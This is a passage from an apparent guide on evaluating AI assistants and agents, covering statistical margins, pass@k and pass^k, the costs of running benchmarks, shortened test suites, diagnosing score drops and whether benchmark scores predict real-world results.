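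Public leaderboards usually show only total scores, so readers cannot pair the results themselves. They can instead use Wang's rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For two models that score around 80% on a 500-task benchmark, this gives a margin of about ±3.5 points. A smaller gap is weak evidence that one model is better, even before allowing for differences in how each developer ran the test.

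### Counting related tasks in groups

These calculations all assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the shop wrote its 200 tasks by taking 50 real complaints and wording each in four ways. If the assistant misunderstands the rule for gift cards, it will probably fail all four versions of the gift-card complaint. If the four results are always the same, the shop effectively has only 50 tasks, and the margin around a score of 80% is ±11 points instead of ±5.5.

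Miller measured this effect using Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating every question as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, grouping the translations of each problem nearly doubled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, grouping related questions made little difference, which shows that results on related questions aren't always strongly correlated.

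If every group is the same size, the shop can average the four results for each complaint and calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. Miller provides a more general formula for groups of different sizes. Comparisons between versions also need to account for these groups. If 12 of the 14 tasks that only the new version passed are variants of three complaints, most of the evidence for an improvement comes from those three complaints.

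### Choosing the best of many versions

A team that tries enough versions will eventually find one that seems better only by luck. Suppose the shop tests 20 small changes to the assistant's instructions, and none has any real effect. Each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

The winner's score will also be too high. If all 20 versions would average 80% over many runs, and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. Running one version many times and reporting only its best run has the same effect. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 31.4%, but its best run scored 32.4%.

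One remedy is to require stronger evidence by dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 20. A difference then has to exceed about three standard errors instead of two. In the shop's paired comparison, an improvement would have to be at least 6.7 points instead of 4.3, so the shop would miss more real improvements.

It is usually better to choose a winner on the existing suite and then compare it with the current version on fresh tasks. That leaves only one comparison, and the winner's score isn't inflated by having suited the old tasks by chance. Chance can also mislead the shop if it compares two versions once but splits the results by product, customer age and payment method until it finds a difference. It should decide on the main comparison beforehand and run another test to check anything else it finds.

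### Passing once and passing every time

An average pass rate of 80% could mean that the assistant has an 80% chance of passing each task, or that it always passes 160 tasks and always fails the other 40. Two measures help distinguish these cases: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and a pass^3 of 0.75³, or 42%.

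pass@k suits work in which something can pick out a good attempt, such as code with thorough tests. pass^k suits a customer-service agent that should give the same answer whenever someone makes the same request.

These figures have to be calculated separately for each task and then averaged. If a task passes c of n trials, the estimates for it are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

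where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. For example, if the assistant passes a task in four of five trials, there are ten ways to choose two of them, and six of those pairs contain only passes. pass^2 is therefore 60%.

Raising the average pass rate to the power k gives pass^k only if every task is equally hard. The assistant with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%, while the one that always passes the same 160 tasks has a pass^5 of 80%. Real agents fall in between, as two examples from Bjarnason and colleagues show.

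| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5, task by task | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass@5, from the average | 88% | 99% |
| pass^5, task by task | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass^5, from the average | 0.5% | 10% |

Using the average success rate greatly overstates how much retries help and how inconsistent the agents are. Anthropic's description of pass@k approaching 100% and pass^k falling to zero after ten trials is accurate only for tasks with a moderate chance of success. If an agent can never do a task, its pass@k stays at zero however many times it tries.

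The average raised to the power k gives the chance that k different customers with randomly chosen requests all get the right result. The ordinary average is enough to estimate the shop's total number of mistakes, and comparing that average with pass^k helps the shop decide what to fix. The assistant may be missing a rule if the same 40 tasks fail every time, but if different tasks fail on each run, it probably has the rules and applies them inconsistently.

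*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this kind of consistency. It is the chance that an agent passes the same task in all k runs, averaged over tasks. In the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, an agent has to change orders and handle returns for a simulated customer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed about 61% of the tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have passed some tasks almost every time. The customer was itself a language model that phrased its messages differently in each run, so the drop partly reflects the agent's sensitivity to wording.

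GPT-4o is now an old model, but the latest models are still inconsistent. In Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models got at least one right answer in every family of four similar questions. When they had to answer correctly every time, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. These models evidently have the necessary abilities but don't use them consistently. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

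The questions are easy for people, but each family began with one that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. So leading models would probably be more consistent on everyday questions.

According to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. The exam's 544 questions come from only 136 families, so the margin of error could be as much as ±4.5 points. Models with close scores may be equally consistent, and comparing them family by family would be a better way to tell.

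### When a small suite is enough

Anthropic advises beginning with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes tend to have large effects. Large effects take fewer tasks to detect than the four-point improvement for which the shop needs 480. Suppose an early version of the assistant passes 12 of 30 tasks. After the shop gives it a tool for looking up orders, it passes 24, including 13 that the old version failed, and fails only one that the old version passed. The improvement is 40 ± 20 points, so 30 tasks are more than enough to detect it.

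Later changes usually have smaller effects. A four-point improvement on 30 tasks means passing about one more task, which could easily happen by chance. The shop therefore needs more tasks as the assistant gets better, which Anthropic also acknowledges.

Having very hard tasks does not justify ranking models by a few points on a benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks. Some evaluators defend small suites because nobody can guess the answer to a very hard task. Wang accepts this argument for a model that solves an important open problem, where a single success is convincing. But once models have solved some of the tasks in a suite, chance affects the differences between their scores just as it does on easier benchmarks.

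Small suites also measure rare failures poorly. If the assistant passes all 30 tasks, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. A better rule is that after passing all n tasks, the assistant's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 10% for 30 tasks.

This also affects the shop's limit of 8% on wrong payouts. Version A wrongly paid four of the 76 claims it should have refused, or 5%, but the true rate could be above the limit. The Wilson interval, which works better than the simple formula when there are few failures, runs from 2% to 13%. To get the whole interval below 8% with the measured rate still at 5%, the shop would need a little over 300 claims that should be refused.

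## What evaluation costs and where money can be saved

More tasks, trials and human labels all make a score more trustworthy, but a team with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The choice is easier once the team separates one-time costs from those that recur with every new model.

### Where the money goes

| Cost | For each new product | For each new model or version |
|---|---|---|
| Building and checking tasks | Nearly all of the work | Repairs and replacements |
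| Expert labels | A first calibration set | Fresh labels if the outputs have changed |
| Model runs | A few pilot runs | Every task, multiplied by the number of trials |
| AI judge runs | A few pilot runs | Every trial that code can't grade |
| Engineering | The harness, a test database and substitute tools | Usually small adjustments |
| Upkeep | Continues as long as the suite is in use | Extra work when an interface changes |

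Engineering and upkeep are easy to underestimate. Kapoor and colleagues say that before they built a shared harness, setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week. During their tests, OpenAI removed a setting from the interface of two of its models, which broke several scaffolds.

Staff time is also hard to measure. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who build products with language models, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. They received 332 responses, 182 of which covered work with language models. The most widely reported problem was manual effort, which 76.6% of respondents reported. The survey figure doesn't measure how many hours they spent, though van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, cite it as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.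 The response rate was also under 3%, and people with testing problems may have been more likely to reply.

About 40% of respondents also had trouble evaluating a product after moving it to another model. One manager told Nahar and colleagues that after such a change, "you have to go through everything again". Only 30% had automated their tests to run on a schedule. These figures are from 2024, and more teams have probably automated since.

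### Measured costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides the most detailed public accounts of what agent tests cost. Its nine benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Kapoor and colleagues built a harness that spread the trials over hundreds of rented computers, cutting the running time from weeks to hours, and recorded the cost of every call to a model. The 21,730 trials cost about $40,000 in 2025, or $1.84 each.

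Costs varied widely around that average. One run of the cheapest benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, cost $13 on average, while one run of Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, cost more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

Research tasks can cost much more. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, estimated in April that evaluating one agent on all 20 costs about $9,500. Running the agent's model costs about $8,000, or $400 per paper. An AI judge costs another $1,320, and the rest pays for processors. *PaperBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, put the judge's cost at about $66 per paper, far less than an expert would charge. A version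 of the benchmark that skips running the agent's code costs about $4,200, but it can't show whether that code reproduces the paper's results.

Later figures are in the same range. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported in June 2026 that running Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, cost $9,940, compared with $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8.

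The scaffold can change the cost of an evaluation even when the tasks stay the same. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that in a $22,000 set of tests by the Exgentic project, the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks, and that the scaffold was a major cause. Kapoor and colleagues report a ninefold gap on Online Mind2Web, where GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% for $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse scored 40% for $1,577. Those two runs also used different models, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to the scaffold.

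On eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper run did as well as or better than the most expensive one, so a high price doesn't guarantee a good result. A team choosing a model should therefore record the cost of each run next to its score.

### Why falling prices have not lowered bills

The price of a given level of performance is falling quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a fixed score on several popular benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Roodman (2026) puts the fall at a factor of 13 a year since 2023 in *The plunging price of thought*. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The later model cost more per token,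 so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three.

Evaluators rarely benefit from this because they mostly want to test the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period. The cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose because the models were larger and wrote out more reasoning.

The cost of running an agent grows faster than the number of steps in its task, because the agent usually rereads the whole transcript before each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, a 10-step task requires reading 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of text, and a 20-step task requires reading 210, almost four times as much.

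Providers charge less for text that the model has already processed, but an evaluation can still cost more if the model writes more. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the price of such text by 75%. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that this saved about $1.40 per task on its Intelligence Index. But Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, and the cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.76.

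A new model can cost less to test than an older one. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 and cost a quarter less per task. Lowering the reasoning setting can also save money. At one step below its maximum setting, Fable 5.1 scored 65 instead of 66 and cost $2.72 per task instead of $3.76. A team can only save money this way if its product will also use the lower setting.

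It is also uncertain how fast prices are falling. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by only about half each year over 2025 and 2026. Zhu also finds that the price per completed task stopped falling. The studies cover different periods and measure prices differently, so they may not contradict each other, but a team should not count on its testing bill shrinking by itself.

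Unlike a benchmark operator, the refund shop doesn't need the most capable model available. If last year's performance is good enough, the shop can look for a cheaper model that matches it, which would lower the cost of both the tests and the live assistant.

### Testing on fewer tasks

Some tasks don't help tell models apart, because every model passes them or every model fails them.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this idea precise. It estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model from a table of past results. In its simplest form, the chance that a model passes a task is

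p = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The information one trial gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing the task. This is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. When p is 95%, it is only about 0.05, so a trial on a task the model passes half the time is worth about five trials on one it passes 95% of the time. More elaborate versions of the statistical model also estimate how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones.

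This works very well for tests made up of separate questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. It also describes tinyBenchmarks, which used item response theory to choose 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions and estimated models' full scores with an error of about 2%.

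Agent tests can be shortened much less. They often have only 50 to 300 tasks, and the result of each long trial depends partly on chance. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) took eight agent benchmarks and tried keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. This rule did not suit one benchmark, which had just four such tasks. On the other seven, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The Hugging Face article describes this as a reduction of 2 to 3.5 times, but 44% to 70% is a reduction of 1.8 to 3.3 times.

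The smaller task sets mostly preserved the rankings. On tau-bench's airline tasks, the rule kept 28 of 50 tasks, and the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. Random selections of about the same size averaged 0.86, and the lowest was 0.71. Choosing the hardest tasks was the worst method, because most agents failed them and so got similar scores.

The smaller set predicted scores less well than rankings. Ndzomga tested whether a set chosen using some scaffolds would work for agents built on another. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the set still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But it explained only 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% in an easier test that included familiar scaffolds. The pairs in the wrong order are probably those with close scores, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing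 between.

Zhu's price estimates also show that a stable ranking can hide a large error. The estimates use benchmark scores to measure quality. Leaving out benchmarks that models might have seen in training barely affected the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimated yearly price fall by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6.

The shop therefore could not use a shortened suite to check that its assistant wrongly pays fewer than 8% of excluded claims. The raw score would be misleading, since an assistant that passes 86% of the full suite might pass only half of the mid-difficulty tasks that remain. The shop would also lose the easy tasks, which help it notice when an update has broken something basic.

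Ndzomga estimates that before shortening a suite, an operator has to run five to ten agents on every task, and about 15 for a stable selection of tasks. If models suddenly improve, the selection can become outdated, and the operator then has to run the full suite again. Shortening the suite makes sense for a public leaderboard that tests dozens of agents, but a team comparing two versions will rarely recover the cost of the initial runs.

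### Staged testing and cheaper judges

A team with many candidates can start with a cheap test and run the full one only on the best. Suppose the shop has ten versions of its assistant's instructions and each trial costs $0.40. Running every version five times on each of 200 tasks would cost $4,000. The shop could instead run each version once on 50 separate tasks for $200, then run the full test on the best two for $800, saving $3,000.

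The best version may score poorly in the first round by chance, so the shop should drop only the versions that are clearly worse, and keep a third or fourth if the results are close.

Using a cheaper judge can also save money. The Hugging Face article estimates that using OpenAI's o1 as PaperBench's judge would cost about $830 per paper instead of $66. At that price, grading would cost more than twice as much as the work being graded. A cheaper judge is a good choice if people check a sample of its verdicts and find its error rates acceptable. About half of the respondents to Nahar and colleagues' survey had used AI judges, and some teams had the judge do a first check before people reviewed its results. A few used AI judges to check whether generated code was correctly formed, which ordinary code does better and almost for free.

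If the system under test is expensive, the models used to run the test may add little to the bill. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) estimates that when a leading model plays the customer-service agent, the simulated customer and other testing software add well under 1% to the total cost. Most of the money goes on the agent's output, so in that case a team saves more by cutting wasteful trials than by finding a cheaper simulated customer.

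The shop can regrade stored transcripts without repeating the runs. It can also reuse the old version's results in later comparisons, provided that the model, tools and test environment have not changed.

### A budget for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop compares two versions of its assistant on 200 tasks, with five trials per task. At $0.40 a trial, this costs 200 × 5 × 2 × $0.40 = $800. Doing this every week costs $41,600 a year. The $0.40 is realistic. In the data Ndzomga collected, the airline tasks in tau-bench cost a median of $0.44 each, although individual agents ranged from $0.01 to $3.61.

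If the AI judge costs one cent per trial, it adds $20 to each comparison. Labelling 200 outputs at six minutes each takes 20 hours, which costs another $800 if staff time is $40 an hour.

The next table shows how precisely each plan would measure the difference between the two versions. It uses the variation from the shop's earlier comparison, assumes half of that variation comes from randomness between trials, and leaves out grading mistakes.

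| Plan | Model cost per comparison | Cost if run weekly for a year | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 trial each | $160 | $8,320 | ±4.3 points |
| 200 tasks, 5 trials each | $800 | $41,600 | ±3.4 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 trial each | $320 | $16,640 | ±3.1 points |
| 400 tasks, 2 trials each | $640 | $33,280 | ±2.7 points |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 trial each | $800 | $41,600 | ±1.9 points |

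For this comparison, adding new tasks is a better use of money than repeating trials. Running 400 tasks once costs less than half as much as running 200 tasks five times, and the result is slightly more precise. Even unlimited trials on the original 200 tasks would only match the precision of running 400 tasks once.

If each new task takes an hour to write and check, adding 200 costs $8,000. The larger suite saves $480 a week compared with the five-trial plan, so it recovers that cost in about 17 weeks. Going to 1,000 tasks would cost $32,000 and save nothing on model runs. That is hard to justify unless the shop needs to detect a two-point difference.

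The shop still needs some repeated trials to measure consistency, but it could run them only before major releases. It also may not need a full comparison every week. If it releases a new version once a month, 12 comparisons on 400 tasks each cost $3,840 a year. A weekly check of the live version on 50 tasks adds $1,040. The total is $4,880, about an eighth of the original plan's cost.

Human labels are a better use of money when the shop wants to know how often the assistant's replies are true. With 200 labelled replies and 1,000 others that only the AI judge has scored, the best correction method described earlier gives a margin of ±4.4 points. Generating and judging another 9,000 replies would cost about $3,700 and reduce the margin only to ±4.3, while having people label another 200 would cost $800 and reduce it to ±3.2.

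None of these plans corrects wrong answer keys, so the shop should first pay for a few days of reading tasks and transcripts.

### Who can afford to test the newest models

Many companies can manage a budget of a few thousand dollars, but independent tests of the newest models can cost far more. Repeating every run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running six models on PaperBench three times each would cost over $150,000. The article argues that universities, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits, so AI companies increasingly produce the only reliable evidence about their own products.

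The concern is justified for long agent tasks, where compression saves little and repeated trials matter most. Even the leaderboard depended partly on free credits that OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues to test its models. A company could withdraw such support, though accepting it does not mean the results were biased.

Waiting for prices to fall would make these tests cheaper, but the results might come too late. Cottier (2025) points out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that a new ability is expensive only at first. Thorough testing of leading models might cost millions of dollars a year, but many people will soon be able to afford the same abilities. Paying for expensive tests early gives governments and companies time to prepare. This is a good argument for publicly funding tests for dangerous abilities, but a much weaker one for funding ordinary product tests,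 because a shop loses little by waiting for a cheaper model.

Shared infrastructure can reduce the duplication. The harness from Kapoor and colleagues is free to use, and they report that it cut benchmark setup from weeks to hours. They also published their transcripts, which others can study without paying to rerun the trials. Ndzomga could test ways of shortening benchmarks only because their leaderboard and Terminal-Bench publish results for every agent on every task. Ndzomga wants all operators to release a simple file of such results, which would cost them almost nothing. A project called Every Eval Ever is developing a common format for these results.

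Using every expensive result twice would halve the cost, which is roughly what Ndzomga's rule already achieves on agent tests. The Hugging Face article's claim that such reuse would save more than every compression method combined is therefore probably too optimistic.

Sharing also has risks. Published tasks and transcripts can end up in training data, and an error in a popular harness can affect everyone who uses it. The leaked examples in tau-bench's scaffold came with the benchmark's official code, so any team that used that scaffold would have inherited them. Some duplicate runs are therefore worth paying for as independent checks. It would make sense for public funders to pay for a common harness and a first set of repeated runs, and for other groups to rerun a small random sample. Companies would still have to pay to test their own products, because nobody else has their policies, tools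 or customers.

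## Acting on results and keeping the evaluation current

A team can get a precise score and still not know what to change. This was the most common problem in interviews that van der Maden and colleagues held between February and May 2025 with 19 people who build products on language models. The participants worked on products such as clinical note-taking, legal research and voice assistants for cars, in organisations ranging from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. They described ten evaluation practices.

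| Practice | People who described it |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Consulting experts throughout development | 15 |
| Turning vague goals into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to measure | 13 |
| Trying the product informally | 12 |
| Turning one-off checks into reusable tools | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
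| Documenting methods and decisions | 6 |

The participants also described five difficulties. Ten people struggled to agree on goals, 13 struggled to define what "good" meant, 13 struggled to choose a method, and ten faced technical limits or a shortage of staff. Seventeen reported having results they couldn't turn into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

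One reason is that feedback often describes an overall impression. A tester told one team that its chatbot was patronising, but the team couldn't tell from this whether to change the chatbot's tone, the length of its replies or the order of its questions. Another reason is that many parts of a product can cause the same low score. One participant asked, "Which dials do I change?" In a third team, nobody would say what should happen if the product scored 0.5 for keeping to its source documents, or whether any score was bad enough to justify withdrawing it.

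The sample is small, and people who join such a study probably care about evaluation more than most. The interviews are good evidence that the gap exists in many kinds of organisation, but not of how common it is.

### Informal inspection and formal suites

Practitioners use "vibe check" to mean trying a product without fixed criteria to see how it feels. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are necessary because a general-purpose model behaves unpredictably in a specific product and people can legitimately disagree about what a good answer is. Earlier studies treated them as a stopgap until better metrics arrive. In the Van der Maden study, one participant who was building a creative writing assistant read characters' lines aloud, asked whether they sounded like real people, and recorded marks in a large spreadsheet. Another drew up a list of criteria by examining their own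 reactions to the outputs.

Watching users can also correct developers' view of what counts as a bug. In one session, the technical staff thought the system had a bug, but the user thought it had done exactly what they wanted.

Anthropic says teams can make a lot of progress at first with manual testing and intuition, but that this approach breaks down once the product has many users. If users complain that the product feels worse after an update, a team without an evaluation suite has to guess whether they are right. Anthropic also says teams with suites can adopt a new model in days, while others face weeks of testing. It supports these claims with examples but no measurements, and it benefits when customers upgrade quickly because it sells models.

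Inspection can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for, but it is a poor way to measure how common failures are. If 5% of the refund assistant's replies contain a certain mistake, someone who reads ten replies has only a 40% chance of seeing it. Reading ten more after a repair won't show whether the rate has fallen to 3%. The shop should use inspection to find new kinds of failure and the suite to measure how often they happen.

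### Tracing a fall in score

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. Suppose the refund assistant passes 172 of its 200 tasks in March but only 150 in April, so its score falls from 86% to 75%. Between the two runs, the shop rebuilt the search that retrieves its refund policy, edited the assistant's instructions, switched to a new model and replaced its AI judge.

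The shop should first rerun the April version to see how much its score varies by chance. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes simulated support conversations for the bank Nubank, uses six runs of an unchanged configuration for this purpose.

The judge is the cheapest possible cause to check, because the shop can regrade its saved transcripts without running the assistant. At one cent per trial, regrading 200 transcripts costs $2. If the March judge passes 156 of the April transcripts (78%) and the April judge passes 166 of the March transcripts (83%), the change of judge explains three points of the fall. Staff can find out which judge is right by reading the transcripts on which the two disagree. If the April judge is right, the March score should have been 83%.

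The shop then keeps one judge and restores the other components separately.

| Version, scored by the March judge | Score |
|---|---|
| April version | 78% |
| April version with the March policy search | 85% |
| April version with the March instructions | 79% |
| April version with the March model | 77% |
| March version | 86% |

The three extra runs cost $240. Each comparison has a margin of about four points, so the gain from restoring the old search is clear, but the other two differences could be due to chance. The transcripts might show that the new search returns the 30-day rule for unused items when a customer reports a fault. To confirm this, the shop can paste the correct section of the policy into the April assistant's input. If the failures disappear, the assistant can apply the policy and only the search needs repair.

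Components can also interact. A new instruction to rely only on the retrieved policy may cause failures only when the search fetches the wrong rule, in which case restoring either component fixes the problem. Two separate faults may also each be enough to fail the same tasks, so that restoring only one component does nothing. If no single change helps, the shop should try restoring two components at a time.

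Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a real search of this kind. In April 2026, the company added a line to the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, telling it to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the word limit. It says the limit had done harm when combined with other prompt changes. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever the prompt changes.

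### Whether scores predict results in use

Even people who build benchmarks have misjudged what scores mean in practice. On an Epoch AI podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected models that could answer GPQA's science questions to affect the economy much more than they did. His colleague Greg Burnham replied that people expect more from benchmarks than they should, and that AI has already had a large effect on the world. Burnham had said earlier that the safe conclusion from a good score is that the model can do tasks like those in the benchmark. A product team therefore has to check separately whether its scores predict what happens to users.

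The most direct check is a live experiment, or A/B test, which randomly gives some customers the old version and others the new one. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains why a judge that agrees with people is not enough to replace such experiments. The team needs to know whether changes that raise the suite score also improve the live result. To find out, it has to record how many similar past changes affected both the score and the live result.

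In Schultzberg's example, a team has a support agent and a suite that measures whether its replies resolve requests correctly under the policy. The live result is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a transfer to staff or another contact within seven days. Schultzberg assumes that the team has data on 200 past changes to the agent, and that true changes in score explain 60% of the variation in true live effects. Without a live experiment, the team could keep the risk of a wrong decision at 10% or less only by releasing changes that raised the score by at least 2.9 points and rejecting those that lowered it by at least 3.0. Even with this fairly strong relationship between score and live result, 80% of changes would fall between those thresholds and still need an experiment.

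Random error in the suite and the live experiments can hide the relationship. In the same example, a simple calculation would suggest that the score explains only 24% of the variation when it actually explains 60%. A biased judge can be worse. If it recognises good replies 90% of the time for the old version but 87% for the new one, a real improvement of 2.0 points appears as a fall of 0.25.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines on its readers. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The ratings were precise, but across 183 comparisons they explained only about 2% of the variation in how the headlines affected clicks. The weak relationship is not surprising, since a clear headline can remove the reason to click, but it shows that a precise score can be useless for a particular decision.

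*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful attempt, at Meta, to predict how changes to a conversational assistant would affect how much people use it. A model trained on past conversations scored the assistant's replies to 4,832 fixed prompts by how likely the user was to return within six hours. A formula then combined that score with other information, such as whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one.

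They kept the formula fixed and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Of these, 68 showed a clear live effect. The formula correctly predicted 58 of the 68 and never predicted the wrong direction. The raw score got 24 right and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

Almost all of that improvement came from comparisons between models in different tiers, where the raw score was nearly always backwards. Within the same tier, the formula got 25 of 33 clear effects right and the raw score got 23. A team that is only editing its instructions can therefore expect little from such a formula. Li and colleagues use theirs to choose which candidates to test live, and still rely on experiments before a launch.

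The choice of live result matters too. Meta counted a quick return as a good sign, but a refund customer who comes back within six hours probably still has a problem. Nubank measured customers' ratings instead (Gupta, Moneda and Alcobaça, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). Its team developed a card-delivery agent with the help of AI judges, and live experiments showed a 37-percentage-point gain in the agent's Net Promoter Score, which is based on how likely customers are to recommend a service. That is strong evidence for the finished agent, but one success can't show how well the judges' scores predict the effect of the next change.

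The refund shop doesn't have 200 past changes to learn from, and its live experiments will be imprecise. If 20% of 1,000 customers contact the shop again under the old version and 17% of another 1,000 do under the new one, the estimated improvement is 3 ± 3.4 percentage points. With 5,000 customers in each group, the margin would be ±1.5.

Staff can also check a random sample of real decisions. Based on the suite, the shop expected version A to be right for 82% of real customers. Suppose staff review 200 of its live decisions, including the refusals it proposed, and agree with 140, or 70%. The gap is 12 ± 9 points, too large to attribute to chance. The shop should then look for kinds of request that are common in live use but rare in the suite.

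Complaints help to find those gaps. For each justified complaint, staff can check whether any task in the suite would have caught the failure. A thumbs-down button is less informative because, as a participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study who worked on legal research said, it cannot show which of several possible failures occurred. Some teams therefore add a menu of likely reasons.

If the shop eventually trusts its suite enough to release some changes without a live experiment, it should still run experiments on a few of those changes, chosen at random. Otherwise, as Schultzberg points out, it could not tell if higher scores had stopped leading to better results.

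### Passing tests and being accepted by experts

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* compares models' automated test scores with expert acceptance, as judged by project maintainers. After adjustment for how strictly the maintainers judged human work, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than with the maintainers. The maintainers' scores also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly across successive models, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a very large margin of error, when the analysis included only models that had led the benchmark at their release.

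The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes are more useful than the gap alone. Claude Opus 4 passed barely more reviews than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected fixes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. A score that treats all rejections alike would hide that progress. The maintainers also looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected good work on only one. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 18%, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that tests written for one specific change are often too strict.

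The FrontierCode benchmark judges code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They set the criteria for acceptance, and the benchmark applies them with automated tests, rubrics and other checks. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reports that FrontierCode passes bad work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

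Some criteria are blocking, meaning a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each model's score is an average over five attempts, and that an attempt also scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark that places more emphasis on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the code, the agent should also fix the same bug in a related part. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the benchmark's release, 45.5%. Meeting a maintainer's written criteria is closer to real work than passing a project's existing tests, but the criteria can still miss problems the maintainer would notice in a review. A software company could use the same approach by asking its senior developers what would make them reject a change, then checking some of the automatic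 verdicts against the developers' own.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Users sometimes notice a fault before testing reveals it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs outside the models themselves that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September.

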